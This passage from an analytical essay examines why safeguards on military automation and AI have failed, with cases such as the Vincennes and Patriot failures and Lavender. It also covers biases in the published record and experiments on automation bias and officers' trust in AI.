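| Nuclear weapons | Two-person rule, locks, electrical isolation | Followed unevenly; outpaced in October 1962 | Sandia engineers | The armed forces resisted refits for years | Yes in the warheads, no in crews' habits |
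| Sergeant York gun | Operational testing | Followed, but only after buying began | The Pentagon's test office | The defense secretary cancelled the gun | A later programme also started too early |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Identification and radio warnings | Followed but outpaced | An Aegis engineer; Dubai's authorities | Designers left out a climb indicator; ships got airline schedules | Partly; an Aegis cruiser shot down an American jet in 2024 |
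| Patriot, 1991 | Advice against long running times | Outpaced | Israeli commanders with data recorders | Engineers fixed the software but set no time limit | No repeat is known |
| Patriot, 2003 | Operators who could overrule the software | Outpaced | Testers and John Hawley | Developers corrected only part of the fault | Partly; tests still produced similar errors in 2017 |
| Destroyers, 2017 | Certified crews | Waived | GAO and a Navy panel | The Pentagon drew up a training schedule but did not follow it | Partly; crews were still short in 2024 |
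| Afghan air strikes, 2009 | Limits on bombing houses | Mostly followed | The commander himself, after Granai | He tightened the rules | Deaths stayed lower in 2010; rules for later wars were looser |
| Lavender, 2023 | Human review and supporting intelligence | Reportedly relaxed by wartime orders | The army's own sample check | Officers accepted the error rate | No fix is known |
| Minab school, 2026 | Target checks and civilian-harm specialists | Outpaced, after staff cuts | One analyst, from 2019 | The note stayed in an unconnected system | Too early to tell |

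### Why warnings failed

Most crews followed their procedures, so disobedience explains little of this record. The procedures assumed more time, better information or a different enemy than the crews had. Formal waivers mattered most for the destroyers.

Warnings usually failed because the people who received them had no authority to act or had a schedule to keep. *Machine Failing* adds an early example from the Vincennes case. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, wanted its displays to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had used similar systems at sea during the Vietnam War, and he recalls screaming at his boss about the indicator, but the designers left it out. According to Jaffe, the Navy discussed the written requirements with the engineers in one meeting of a few hours, so sailors had little chance to support him. Decades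 later, the team that modernised the McCain's bridge did not consult the Navy's own experts on how people use machines.

Changes to equipment have generally lasted longer than changes to habits. A safety switch in a warhead works whether or not the crew remembers why it is there, while training and staffing need money every year. The submarine programme is the main exception, because annual training and outside audits maintain the habits. The Afghan directive is a partial exception, since it changed conduct within months without new equipment.

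Two other cases fit the pattern poorly. When the Air Force halted ground-collision software in the 1990s, it delayed a good system and people died as a result, so slowing adoption isn't always safer. Ukraine has few independent checks on its drones, but its pilots correct many mistakes quickly because they see the results within minutes.

### What the record leaves out

Investigators study accidents that happened rather than those that were prevented, which makes armed forces look more careless than they are. Suppose a navy receives 200 safety warnings a year, acts on 180 and ignores 20, and one of the 20 ends in deaths. Historians will find that one ignored warning and probably none of the 180 the navy acted on. Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it did when it was one of 200.

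Some evidence avoids the problem of hindsight. *Machine Failing* notes that GAO did its interviews about Aegis testing between September 1987 and March 1988, before the Vincennes shootdown. GAO had already found a long list of limitations, including that crews in tests at sea could work out roughly when a mock attack would come and from where. But *Machine Failing* studies only three accidents and one success, so it can't show how often the same way of buying software produces systems that work safely.

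Uneventful use rarely gets published, which also makes the record look worse than the reality. The success described in *Machine Failing* became known because it was part of a famous operation. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its own software unit. The software began to fail when the number of flights exceeded what it could handle. Engineers fixed it within 12 hours, testing changes on a separate copy while liaison officers passed on what users needed. The operation flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. Thousands of less notable successes presumably exist. Still, one short mission doesn't show that the software would be safe over years of use.

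However, classified failures and unreported near misses, such as those on carrier decks, make a system look safer than it is. Classified failures also distort comparisons between countries. The United States publishes more about its mistakes than China does, so a count of published accidents would make its forces look more dangerous than China's.

Official inquiries can also blame the wrong people. Fogarty's report on the Vincennes refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. *Machine Failing* explains that boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators, who prefer not to implicate the senior officials who bought the system. The published record therefore probably overstates crews' errors and understates errors in design and purchasing.

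These biases pull in opposite directions, and nobody knows their size. The cases are therefore much better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they fail. Showing that armed forces are safer than hospitals or airlines would require rates for comparable uses, like the aviation accident rates, and no such figures exist for military AI.

### How current AI differs from older automation

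*Machine Failing* argues that lessons from older systems apply to AI because AI also reaches troops as software, with displays, contractors and hurried users. The argument is convincing for training and screen design, but less so for testing. Engineers could trace Patriot's clock error to one rounded number, but a trained model has no equivalent line of code to correct. Learned behaviour therefore weakens caution, although a model trained on enough real flights might have told a Tornado from an enemy missile, which Patriot's fixed criteria failed to do.

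The Navy wrote the requirements for Aegis with Soviet attacks on the open ocean in mind. Companies build commercial language models for the general public, without military requirements for what the models must do or in which conditions. This makes it harder for a force to use them only in conditions where they have been tested. Millions of civilian users do, however, find faults before any soldier does. Their experience is useful evidence of how well a model drafts letters, but very weak evidence of how well it would work in a missile battery.

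Frequent updates can speed up repairs, but they can also outpace testing. Kessel Run's engineers could repair their program overnight, while the Navy expected to need about seven years to put physical throttles back on its destroyers. But if a full trial takes six weeks and troops get a new model every four, the testers will always be reporting on a model that the troops have stopped using. A force could avoid this by keeping the old model until the results arrive, but the Pentagon's 30-day target discourages that. In War on the Rocks (2025), two former directors of the Pentagon's test office wrote that they had seen both the promise of such software and the risks of fielding it without rigorous testing.

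A Patriot battery has one job, but AI now does many jobs within one system. iPress' *Швидкість замість обмірковування. Оборонний ШІ за межами заголовків*, a Ukrainian translation of a commentary from the British institute RUSI, lists tasks for which the Maven Smart System has tools, many of them using AI. They include merging intelligence, identifying objects and people, comparing plans, assigning weapons, estimating harm to civilians and assessing strikes afterwards. If one model both estimated the harm and assessed the result, the same blind spot could distort both. A model that tended to miss people inside buildings would predict few deaths and then find few, so its second error would seem to confirm its first estimate.

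Wide use means more people can report faults, but it also increases the number of outputs that people must check. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that concern from a September hearing in Washington. Frequent updates and wide use help a force adopt AI cautiously only if it collects error reports and can hold back a new version. Learned behaviour and multiple uses make testing harder whatever the force does.

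### Experiments on trust

Human checks on a machine are useful only if the people doing them trust it to the right degree. Trusting it too much is called automation bias, and rejecting its advice even when it is good is called algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, described as coming from either an AI program or a human analyst. The experiment also varied whether this adviser had finished extensive testing or was still undergoing it.

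People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. The differences are modest, and changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. On average, respondents had identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The estimates therefore don't measure how often people relied on AI too much.

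Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all trials, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. In only the trials where the advice was wrong, the shares were about 8 per cent and 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

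Both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures are hard to interpret because they seem to include trials in which the person had already answered correctly. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right. If they did as well in the experiment, they refused useful advice about 30 times out of 60. The public got 52 per cent right in practice and, on the same assumption, refused useful advice about 300 times out of 380. These estimates are rough because time pressure probably lowered both groups' accuracy, but they suggest that under-trust was common in both groups and that cadets may have been better at avoiding it too.

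The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is sensible, but it relies on an honest description. Patriot crews in 2003 trusted their software partly because instructors had taught them to, and a cadet who is told that a poorly tested program is ready could make the same mistake.

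The study has other limits. The cadets were volunteers in a classroom exercise with no lives at stake, and the public had answered three years earlier. Horowitz and Kahn had already argued that armed forces are well placed to use AI carefully, so a replication by sceptics would help. The experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they miss a danger because the machine gives no warning. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly made that kind of error before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

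Good judgment in individual officers may not be enough to prevent too much trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids of varying accuracy, so a better program's rare mistakes could be harder to catch. They also note that procedures can require staff to trust a program more than it deserves. They think this is closer to what happened with Lavender. They attribute its use to the confidence levels commanders accepted, and they think early reports of checks lasting seconds are probably wrong. Training officers to resist automation bias wouldn't correct such a procedure.

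More senior officers are also selective about AI. In October 2023 Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw future generals and admirals. Each officer rated trust in AI in nine invented scenarios of a large war. The scenarios varied in nine ways, including precision, autonomy and the number of civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, these were the average ratings:

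| Feature of the AI in the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Shared control between person and machine | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

International regulation raised officers' trust in a system compared with no regulation, but adoption by a rival such as China did not. Rivalry could still lead to shortcuts, as Scharre argues, because political leaders and senior officials can set the pace whatever their officers think. Lushenko also cites a study of senior British officers with largely consistent results, so the pattern may not be only American.

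The survey measured what officers said about hypothetical weapons, and they might act differently under pressure. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) called it a serious problem that officers can approve the use of systems they don't trust. An officer's doubts about a program may therefore have little effect on whether troops receive it, especially if officers must explain refusals in writing but not approvals.
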